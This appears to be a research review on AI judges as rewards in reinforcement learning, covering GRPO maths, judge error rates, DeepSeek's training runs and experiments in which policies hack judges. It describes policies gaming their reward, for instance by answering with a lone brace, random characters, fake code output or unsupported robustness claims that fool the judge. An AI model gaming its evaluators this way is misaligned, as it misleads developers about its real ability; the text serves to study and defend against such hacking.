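# Keeping AI judges reliable as rewards during long reinforcement learning runs

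## Judges in hybrid rewards and why long training exposes their errors

Reinforcement learning improves a language model, called the policy, by having it write many answers, scoring them, and making the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The score is called the reward. For some tasks, a program called a checker can compute it, for example by running a unit test or comparing a number with a known result. Other tasks have parts that no program can check, and for those parts developers often use a judge, a second language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict or a score. A hybrid reward combines the signals from the checker and the judge. Judges make mistakes, and a policy can raise its reward through those mistakes without doing the task any better. This is called reward hacking, and it has more chances to develop in a longer run.

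In a hypothetical data-analysis task, the policy receives a table of weekly sales from 200 shops, half of which ran a discount, and has to work out how much the discount changed sales and whether the chain should extend it. It writes and runs code, reports a number and adds a paragraph of interpretation. A checker confirms that the code runs and that the number matches a stored result, but it cannot confirm that the interpretation is sound. The shops with the discount may already have been growing faster than the rest, which would make the recommendation wrong even though the arithmetic is right. A judge therefore reads the paragraph and accepts or rejects it. The checker and the judge contribute half a point each to the reward.

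Developers already train models for this kind of work. *DeepAnalyze* (2025) describes a model that acts directly on data and is trained on a curriculum that runs from beginner-level to full data-science tasks. *Sports Agent* (2026), a system for conversational data analysis, splits its rewards much as the example does. When a question has a reference result, the system runs the policy's database queries and checks their output against it. For open-ended analysis, a judge decides three times, independently, whether the policy resolved the question, and the reward is the share of favourable verdicts. In *VeriGraph* (2026), the judge scores open-ended claims for relevance, depth and logical soundness. It receives a summary of the evidence the policy gathered, so that the score does not rest on the judge's prior beliefs.

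A hybrid reward can combine the two signals in ways other than adding them. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write the code behind a chart, sets the judge's score to zero whenever the code crashes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) anchors a model's graded scores to a rule-based verdict because both make mistakes. Simple rules reject right answers over boxing or punctuation, while the judge it examined, OpenAI's o3, gave credit to a partly correct set of solutions.

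### The training loop

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a training step into four parts. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt. The reward function scores each of them. The algorithm compares every score with the rest of the group. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less so. The comparison is what distinguishes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind most of the experiments in this field. It gives each answer an advantage:

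A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger advantage in either direction producing a stronger update.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the discount question. All eight pass the checker, but the judge accepts the paragraphs in only two. Those two answers earn 1 point and the other six earn 0.5. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.217, so the accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. Every answer earned the checker's half point, so it cancels out, and only the judge's verdicts affect what the policy learns from this prompt. If the judge accepts only one answer, that answer's advantage rises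 to +2.65. A mistaken acceptance is therefore reinforced more strongly when the judge accepts few other answers. If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

### Error rates and the strength of the signal

A judge's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers it rejects. Measuring either rate requires gold labels, which are the best available measure of whether each answer is right. Developers keep these labels out of the reward. In the example, a statistician might provide them by reading a sample of the paragraphs.

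Assume for now that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, as if it reached the correct verdict and then sometimes flipped it at random. A right answer earns the judge's reward with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong one with probability FPR. The gap between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which statisticians call Youden's index. Write c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward from the judge is then FPR + J × c. GRPO subtracts the group mean, and because the FPR term is the same for every answer, it cancels. What remains is J × (c − p), where p is the share of right answers in the group. The errors have shrunk the signal by a factor of J and left its direction alone.

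With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1, J is 0.6. In a group where half the answers are right, a perfect judge would score right answers 0.5 above the mean and wrong ones 0.5 below. This judge scores them, on average, 0.3 above and 0.3 below. GRPO then divides these differences by s, and Rad and colleagues show that the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers equals J / s.

They derive from this that the outcome of training depends on the sign of J. When J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards nothing. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero it unlearns the task. As long as J stays above zero, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, so a judge with J = 0.5 should need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. When they flipped rewards for a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, validation accuracy rose with J above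 zero and fell with J below it, as predicted.

In most other experiments, training also worked despite random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%.

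Errors that training survives can still lower its final accuracy. Many runs include a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that under such a penalty random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, however long it runs. Their measured losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, though Gupta and Joshi suspect that an unusual training setup explains part of that. False positives also lower accuracy more than false negatives at the same J. In Rad and colleagues' runs, accuracy reached 20.8% without errors. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

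### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real judges' mistakes cluster around features of the answer, such as a confident tone, a familiar heading or a result that is almost right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, given that the answer is right or wrong, it does not depend on the question or the wording. Otherwise, it is systematic. A policy cannot learn to attract more random errors, but it can learn to write answers with the feature that triggers a systematic one. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

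Suppose the judge in the discount task has one such flaw. It normally accepts 90% of sound paragraphs and 5% of unsound ones, but it always accepts a paragraph that claims the result "holds under alternative specifications", whether or not the code tried any. If s is the share of paragraphs that contain this claim, and we assume for simplicity that the claim is equally common in sound and unsound paragraphs, then J = (1 − s) × 0.85. At the start, 2% of paragraphs contain the claim, so J is 0.83 and the judge looks excellent. But paragraphs with the claim receive more reward than their group's average, so each update makes the claim a little more common. By the time 90% of paragraphs contain it, J has fallen below 0.09, even though the judge's weights and instructions have not changed. The judge now accepts almost every paragraph and its average reward is the highest it has been, but the interpretations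 need not have improved. The judge's reward has diverged from the gold label when it rises like this while the gold label stays flat or falls.

Egashira and colleagues produced this pattern under controlled conditions. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which an exact checker can grade, using versions of the checker with one flaw each. One version accepted any answer close to the true one. Within about 50 steps, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, and true accuracy stalled. Another version accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with the unflawed checker.

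The policy's outputs explain the difference. With the first word, it wrote "Certainly!" and then did the sum. With the second, it wrote imitation Python code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. A trigger that goes with bad work causes collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to die out if it is rare. A trigger that goes with decent work causes a plateau, even if it starts out rare.

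J, measured before training, cannot distinguish these cases. One version of the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version started with fewer false positives but led to worse results, because it pushed the policy steadily towards over- or underestimating. The flaws were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often it does.

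Training does not always amplify a reward's errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined ordinary unit tests that let some incorrect programs through. The share of reward that went to false positives stayed flat in two of its three experimental families and drifted down in the third. Close to half of this leaked reward still went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks, but training did not amplify those bugs. An error rate is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of training unless one also knows whether the policy can reach the errors.

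### Why a fixed test set says little

The usual way to validate a judge is to measure how often it agrees with gold labels on a set of collected answers. The resulting accuracy applies only to those answers. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand lowers this accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it can dominate a training run once the policy learns to trigger it, because training searches for answers the judge rewards. The policy may also get better at the task, which makes its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

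There is direct evidence that test accuracy does not identify which judges are vulnerable. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics against several judges, after adding small amounts of degenerate answers to its fine-tuning data. Before training, the six judges they measured had balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally, between 0.93 and 0.99, yet the policy exploited only some of the judges in that range. Accuracy scored 0.379 as a predictor of exploitation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

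A judge with lower accuracy on a test set can still train a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges mark medical and scientific answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. The judges marked each criterion either as true or false or with a score from 0 to 10. The stronger judge agreed less often with the gold labels when it used the 0 to 10 scale, but policies trained on those scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores produce fewer ties, and GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all have the same score. The gains were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

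Low test accuracy is still a good reason to reject a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges at or below 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it began, while judges at or above 92% improved it. But a high score only describes the judge at the start of the run. Knowing its accuracy later requires labeling a sample of what the policy is writing by then. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

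### The overoptimisation curve

The problem is older than hybrid rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for reward models, which are judges trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" labels instead. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels, and policies were then trained against the smaller models. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

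To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d. Setting the slope to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

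d = exp(α/β − 1)

α measures how much true quality the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β measures how fast that gain wears off. Each time the distance doubles, the gain from moving further falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero and then turns negative. At the peak, the total gain in quality equals β times the distance. At e (about 2.7) times that distance, the formula puts the policy back at its starting quality.

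The peak's position depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, so a modest improvement in a judge can move the peak much further out. Raising the ratio from 3 to 4 moves it from d = 7.4 to d = 20.1. In Gao and colleagues' runs, larger reward models had a lower β and nearly the same α, so their peaks came later and were higher. The formula is an empirical fit, and it fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

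Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift: training moves the policy's answers away from the kind the reward model learned from, which makes its scores less reliable. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not peak sooner. This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. They also cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for policies that could.

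In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They found that quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When limits on this movement were loose, the best results came after only a quarter of the data.

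Gao and colleagues could not determine how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the judge. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses this in a simplified model. For a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy allowed a KL divergence of K, it proves that the achievable gain in gold reward grows like the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Increasing K therefore helps until it reaches log M. Beyond that point, the data cannot support any more gain, and further movement only exploits the reward model's errors. The permitted divergence should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

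The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward closely tracked the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity grows by only 40% over the 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. The tests also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one. Moreover, M is undefined for a prompted language model judge, because nobody trained it on a counted set of comparisons for the task. The result therefore applies only loosely to such judges. Beyond some distance, more training against the same judge stops helping, and nobody can determine that distance from the reward.

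### The main defences

The simplest option is to freeze the judge's weights and instructions for the whole run. This keeps early and late rewards comparable but leaves every flaw in place. Developers can instead update the judge during the run by retraining or re-instructing it, ideally on answers it has just wrongly accepted. Combining several judges helps to the extent that some reject wrong answers that others accept. A stronger judge, perhaps one that reasons at length before its verdict, should accept fewer wrong answers. Developers can also add a critic, a second model whose objections the judge considers before deciding. Finally, they can leave the judge unchanged and watch for divergence between its rewards and gold labels on a sample of answers, so that they can stop the run near the peak in quality as measured by the gold labels.

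## DeepSeek-R1 and a rule-plus-model maths verifier

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept AI judges out of the reasoning part of its best-known training run because it expected the policy to exploit them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was trained on mathematics, coding and logic, with rewards from checking programs alone. One program compared the final answer with a known result or ran the code against tests, and another checked that the output followed the required format. The two scores counted equally. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

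The team said they left reward models out because they had seen policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, whether the models scored final answers or individual reasoning steps. They also said that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training pipeline.

### 400 steps on a preference reward

DeepSeek's second model, R1, had to hold ordinary conversations as well as solve problems. No program can test whether a reply is helpful, so the team trained a judge to do this on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model, compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear preference. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the judge would not learn to reward long ones. They trained a second judge, for safety,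 on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

These precautions did not prevent reward hacking. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues plot the helpfulness judge's reward rising during training while the policy's performance on CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, falls. They attribute this to systematic biases in the judge, which the policy learned to exploit at the expense of what people prefer.

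The plot is good evidence that long training on this judge damaged reasoning, but weaker evidence that the replies became less helpful, because CodeForces measures coding. Even with a perfect helpfulness judge, a policy trained on conversational style might lose coding skill. The appendix describes no human ratings of the same answers and no comparison run without the judge.

The damage could reach coding because R1's final stage trained the same weights on both reasoning and general prompts. Checkers scored the reasoning prompts, including coding problems, and judges scored only the general ones, but bad habits the policy learns on one kind of prompt can carry over to the other.

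To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Those 400 steps are about a twenty-sixth of the length of R1-Zero's run, which used rule-based checkers. The team warns that more steps on the preference reward may lead to hacking, but does not explain how it chose 400.

R1's CodeForces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 in that stage, though the 1,300 steps without the preference reward may account for much of the gain. On two conversational benchmarks, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (ArenaHard). These conversational gains should be discounted somewhat, because both benchmarks use a language model to pick the better answer. DeepSeek had also used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the comparisons that trained its helpfulness judge, so the policy may have learned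 to write answers that suit a particular style of judging.

Outside the reinforcement learning loop, the team did use a judge on reasoning problems. To build fine-tuning data, they had DeepSeek-V3 compare some of the policy's answers with reference answers, and discarded those it marked wrong. If the judge accepted a wrong answer, that added a bad example to the data but didn't lead to hundreds of updates that made the same mistake more common.

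### Judges in DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek has since given judges a larger role. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described using that model as a prompted judge and its votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0% to 89.6%.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still relies on checkers for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it uses a generative reward model, which writes its assessment as text, with a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek merged all these tasks into one stage of reinforcement learning that ran for thousands of steps, so the judge was presumably part of the reward for much longer than the 400 steps in R1.

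DeepSeek dropped R1's rule for mathematical proofs because a correct final answer does not guarantee a valid proof, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge on experts' marks and used it to reward the policy. A second judge checked whether the flaws reported by the first were real, since the first could otherwise earn full reward in its own training by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. The team also retrained the judge as the policy improved, which R1's developers had wanted to avoid because of the extra resources required. Human experts marked the final proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is better evidence than a high score from the judge used to train it.

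*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models that output only a number. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy model itself grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. The report calls this scoring "highly robust" but gives no comparison with gold labels alongside the claim. DeepSeek also trains a separate specialist model for each domain, then has a single model learn from more than ten of them. A flawed writing judge therefore can't degrade the mathematics specialist during its training, but the judge's errors can still reach the final model through the writing specialist.

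### A judge that reviews what the checker rejects

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, added a judge to the part of training where R1's developers had used only checkers, because checkers reject many correct answers. The three popular mathematics checkers they examined almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the right ones. For instance, a checker might reject 45° when the stored answer is π/4. The checkers wrongly rejected answers from stronger models more often, so the problem should grow as policies improve.

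The hybrid reward runs the rule-based checker first. If the checker accepts an answer, the answer earns full reward. If not, a judge model compares it with the stored answer and can overrule the rejection. The judge was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a fixed test set, the combination accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the checker alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

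The gain carried over to training. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the hybrid reward averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks at its best checkpoint, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the checker alone. The judge added 25.7% to training time, but training for longer with the checker alone did not close the gap.

To improve the judge, the team then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own assessments that agreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. This made it a better judge by the usual standard. On answers the checker had rejected, it recovered 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were correct, up from 68%.

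This judge was a worse reward. To get a gold reward for comparison, the team had GPT-4o mark the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Around step 450, the judge's reward rose sharply above the gold reward. The gold reward later fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. Even the best checkpoint from this run reached only 55.6%.

GPT-4o is also a judge, but it was not part of the reward. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers, which no policy had optimised to fool a judge. The exploits in this run, however, were crude enough to leave little doubt.

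Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second set of mathematics questions and on general science. They also tested general-verifier, another small judge that others had already fine-tuned for this job. The policy hacked the team's own judge on all three sets but did not hack general-verifier on any of them.

| Training questions | Before training | Checker alone | With the team's fine-tuned judge | With general-verifier | When the fine-tuned judge's reward left the gold label |
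|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 | about step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 | about step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 | about step 200 |

The mathematics rows give average accuracy on six benchmarks, and the science row gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. The policy trained with the hacked judge scored slightly lower on science than it had before training.

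Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. In one example, the stored answer was 0.3 and the policy answered with a single brace. In its reasoning, the judge described the brace as a set containing the number 0.3 and accepted it. The judge had taken the number from the stored answer, so giving it the right answer, which is normally a safeguard, contributed to the mistake.

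Running the checker first offered no protection, because the checker could approve an answer but not veto one. The false-positive rate of the combination is

FPR = FPR(checker) + (1 − FPR(checker)) × FPR(judge)

where FPR(judge) is the rate among wrong answers that reach the judge. The checker's own rate is close to zero, so the combined rate is almost exactly the judge's. A lone brace fails the checker every time, and that failure is what sends it to the judge. If the judge then accepts it while the rest of the group earns nothing, GRPO reinforces the brace strongly.

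### Generative and discriminative judges

One trained judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, remained reliable. It is a discriminative judge, meaning that it outputs a verdict directly, whereas a generative judge writes out its reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues used it in the same hybrid reward, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold label at every checkpoint they reported, up to step 550. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% in the run with the off-the-shelf judge.

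They offer two explanations. The first is that the policy can influence a generative judge's written reasoning. Once a strange answer has led the judge into a false step, as with the imagined set containing 0.3, the verdict follows from that step. A discriminative judge writes no intermediate text, so it can't be misled in this way. The second is that training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones encourages it to ignore superficial features. A generative judge learns to produce a much wider range of text, and may pick up misleading associations as a result.

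The results of direct attacks on the judges fit this account. The team paired 471 questions with 13 kinds of wrong answer, including symbols, gibberish and bare assertions that the answer was correct. On average, the off-the-shelf judge accepted 12.3% of these and its fine-tuned version accepted 18.8%. xVerify-3B-Ia accepted 0.4% and a version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted 0.1%, so size does not explain the difference. Among general-purpose models, larger ones usually accepted fewer wrong answers, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 12.0%.

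Other results fit less well. Gibberish fooled general-verifier, which is both generative and fine-tuned, more often than it fooled the hacked judge (18.1% against 10.6%), yet the policy never exploited general-verifier. The policy did not exploit the off-the-shelf judge either, although that judge accepted stray symbols 23.6% of the time. The team suspects that its policies were too weak to find that judge's flaws. If so, the run at 57.3% succeeded partly because the policy was limited, and a more capable policy could exploit the same judge.

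The comparison also doesn't establish why only one judge was hacked. xVerify-3B-Ia differs from the hacked judge in size, training and how it delivers a verdict, and its one reported run ended only about 100 steps past the point where the other judge failed. A discriminative judge still looks like the better choice for comparing a short answer with a stored one. That advantage may not extend to the discount task, where the judge has no stored interpretation to compare with and may need to reason about the argument before assessing it.

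### When every answer passes the checker

Many hybrid rewards add the checker's and judge's scores together instead of using the judge as a backup. Under GRPO, giving the checker most of the weight often doesn't contain the judge's errors, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the discount question. The judge scores their interpretations 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and the reward is

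r = 0.8 × checker + 0.2 × judge

In the first case, only answers 1 and 4 pass the checker. In the second, all four pass.

| Answer | Judge's score | Reward, two pass | Advantage, two pass | Reward, all pass | Advantage, all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.92 | +0.93 | 0.92 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | −1.00 | 0.92 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.12 | −1.00 | 0.92 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.98 | +1.07 | 0.98 | +1.73 |

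When two answers pass, the checker's results mostly determine the advantages. Both passing answers get a large positive advantage, and the judge's preference for answer 4 accounts for only 0.14. When all four pass, the same preference accounts for 2.31, about 16 times as much. Training now discourages answer 1, which it strongly encouraged in the first case, even though the answer's checker result and judge score are the same in both cases.

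The judge's weight makes no difference in the second case. Call the weight w, the judge's score q, and the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores m and s. The checker's equal contributions cancel, as before, which leaves

A = w(q − m) / (w × s) = (q − m) / s

Any positive weight on the judge's score cancels out. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.2, answer 4 would still get +1.73. So would an answer that scored 0.61 while the others scored 0.60, provided the spread stays well above the tiny constant in the denominator. If answer 4 earned its higher score by falsely claiming that its result "holds under alternative specifications", training reinforces the false claim at full strength. The same happens when all four answers fail the checker, so the judge's score can strongly reinforce an answer already known to be wrong.

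Groups in which every answer passes become more common as the policy improves. Answers to one prompt are sampled independently, so if each passes with probability p, all the answers in a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1, pass with probability p¹⁶. This is almost zero at p = 0.5, 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.99. As the policy masters the checkable part of its task, its training therefore depends increasingly on the judge.

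All of this assumes that the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as R1's did. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. In the example, it would give answer 4 an advantage of 0.445 when two answers pass and 0.045 when all four pass. The weight would then matter again, since halving it would halve the 0.045. But when all four pass, the judge's scores would still determine which answers are encouraged, because the checker gives them all the same score.

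Discarding uninformative groups does not solve the problem either. Gupta and Joshi mention DAPO, a method that drops any group whose answers all earned the same reward. The four passing answers in the example have different total rewards, so that filter would keep them. A developer could instead drop every group with identical checker results, but that would remove the judge's influence where it is useful, on answers that pass every test and differ only in the quality of their interpretation.

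## Frozen judges on maths problems: how fast and how far they are fooled

Most of the runs described so far used a frozen judge, for good reasons. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a language model on chemistry tasks, freezes its judge because a shifting reward makes it harder for the algorithm to assign credit to the right answers. Freezing is also an experimental control. If the reward rises while the judge stays the same, the policy must have changed, though not necessarily for the better.

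A judge that learns during the run can drift and may even learn to reward the policy's tricks. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes this danger in simulated environments without language models. A reward model that kept learning from the observed reward, with no filter on its data, would have learned to reward the hack. Freezing the model was enough to prevent this when the data gathered before training captured the true goal. In an environment where the data did not capture it, the agent hacked the frozen model and the agent's performance collapsed.

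Freezing also makes scores comparable across the run, because the judge gives the same answer the same score at step 10 and at step 1,000, apart from sampling noise. Developers can measure before training how often it accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, and that rate will still apply at the end.

Average scores are harder to compare because the policy's answers change during training. Suppose the judge in the discount task accepts 90% of sound interpretations and 20% of unsound ones, and 40% of the policy's interpretations are sound. The judge then accepts 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% of them. About 200 steps later, 40% are still sound, but the unsound ones have become persuasive enough for the judge to accept half. The judge now accepts 66% of all interpretations, 18 points more than before, although the policy has not improved.

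Correcting for the judge's known error rates makes this worse. The usual correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the acceptance rate and divides by J. With the rates measured at the start, it gives (0.66 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 66% sound interpretations, which is 26 points too high. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that the correction divides any error caused by a change in the judge's rates by J, and so enlarges it. When Li compared successive versions of coding agents, correcting with the older version's rates raised the error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

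Li's judges accepted more of the failed code changes when a more capable agent had written them, although nobody had trained those agents against the judges. The association is observational, but it suggests that a frozen judge's error rates can rise merely because the answers come from a better model. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which trains an image model to show clothes on a person, reports a similar instability. The judge failed 11% of rubric items in the first five steps, 3% when the reward peaked around step 40 and 19% by the end, although the images were of similar quality.

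### Twelve policy–judge pairs on school maths

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how a frozen judge's errors grow during training. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang then trained them with GRPO against eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 42 runs of 150 to 250 steps across 12 policy–judge pairs.

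Each judge read a problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and gave a one-word verdict on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a continuous score based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no", calibrated on answers the policies had written before training. No checker contributed to the reward, so the runs isolate the judge's half of a hybrid reward.

Some judges accepted about half of the wrong answers before training began, which makes raw false-positive rates hard to compare. Wang therefore used the fooled fraction:

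h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false-positive rate at the start, when Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that 80% of right answers passed. h is 0 if the judge is no worse than it was at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. For example, when the smaller policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86. The judge had therefore lost about four fifths of its initial ability to reject wrong answers (h = 0.595 / 0.735, or about 0.81).

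The onset measures how fast the policy fools the judge. It is the first step at which h reaches a chosen level, 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau measures how far the policy fools the judge, and is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. The table gives both for the smaller policy. AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

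| Judge | AUC | FPR at the start | Onset (h = 0.3), in steps | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.430 | 13 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.450 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.265 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.282 | 23 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
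| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.161 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Averaged over repeated runs, none of the 12 pairs gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on held-out answers at any point. The share of those answers that the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Gao and colleagues measured a curve in which true quality first rises and later falls, but here accuracy had no clear peak at which a developer could have stopped training.

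Wang repeated the training with gold labels as the reward to test whether the judges' errors had prevented improvement. The larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the training method worked and the judges' errors had held accuracy back. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve with the judges is only weak evidence that their errors were the cause. Its collapse with the weakest judges is stronger evidence, because it still scored 0.32 at step 150 when trained with gold labels.

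With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Wang attributed such rises mostly to sharpening, meaning that the policy's random samples increasingly matched the answer that was already most likely. By step 50, the accuracy of this policy's random samples on held-out problems had risen by 0.23, but the accuracy of its most likely answers had risen by only 0.035, which is within the noise. Sharpening also occurred with gold labels, so it is not evidence of hacking, but a developer who checks only sampled training answers can mistake greater consistency for new ability.

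The judges accepted ordinary wrong solutions rather than strange strings like those in Huang and colleagues' runs, so a filter for nonsense would not have helped. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out how many pictures three people had drawn, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored it 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 accepted answers labelled wrong, 127 had set the problem up incorrectly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In all but one pair, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected.

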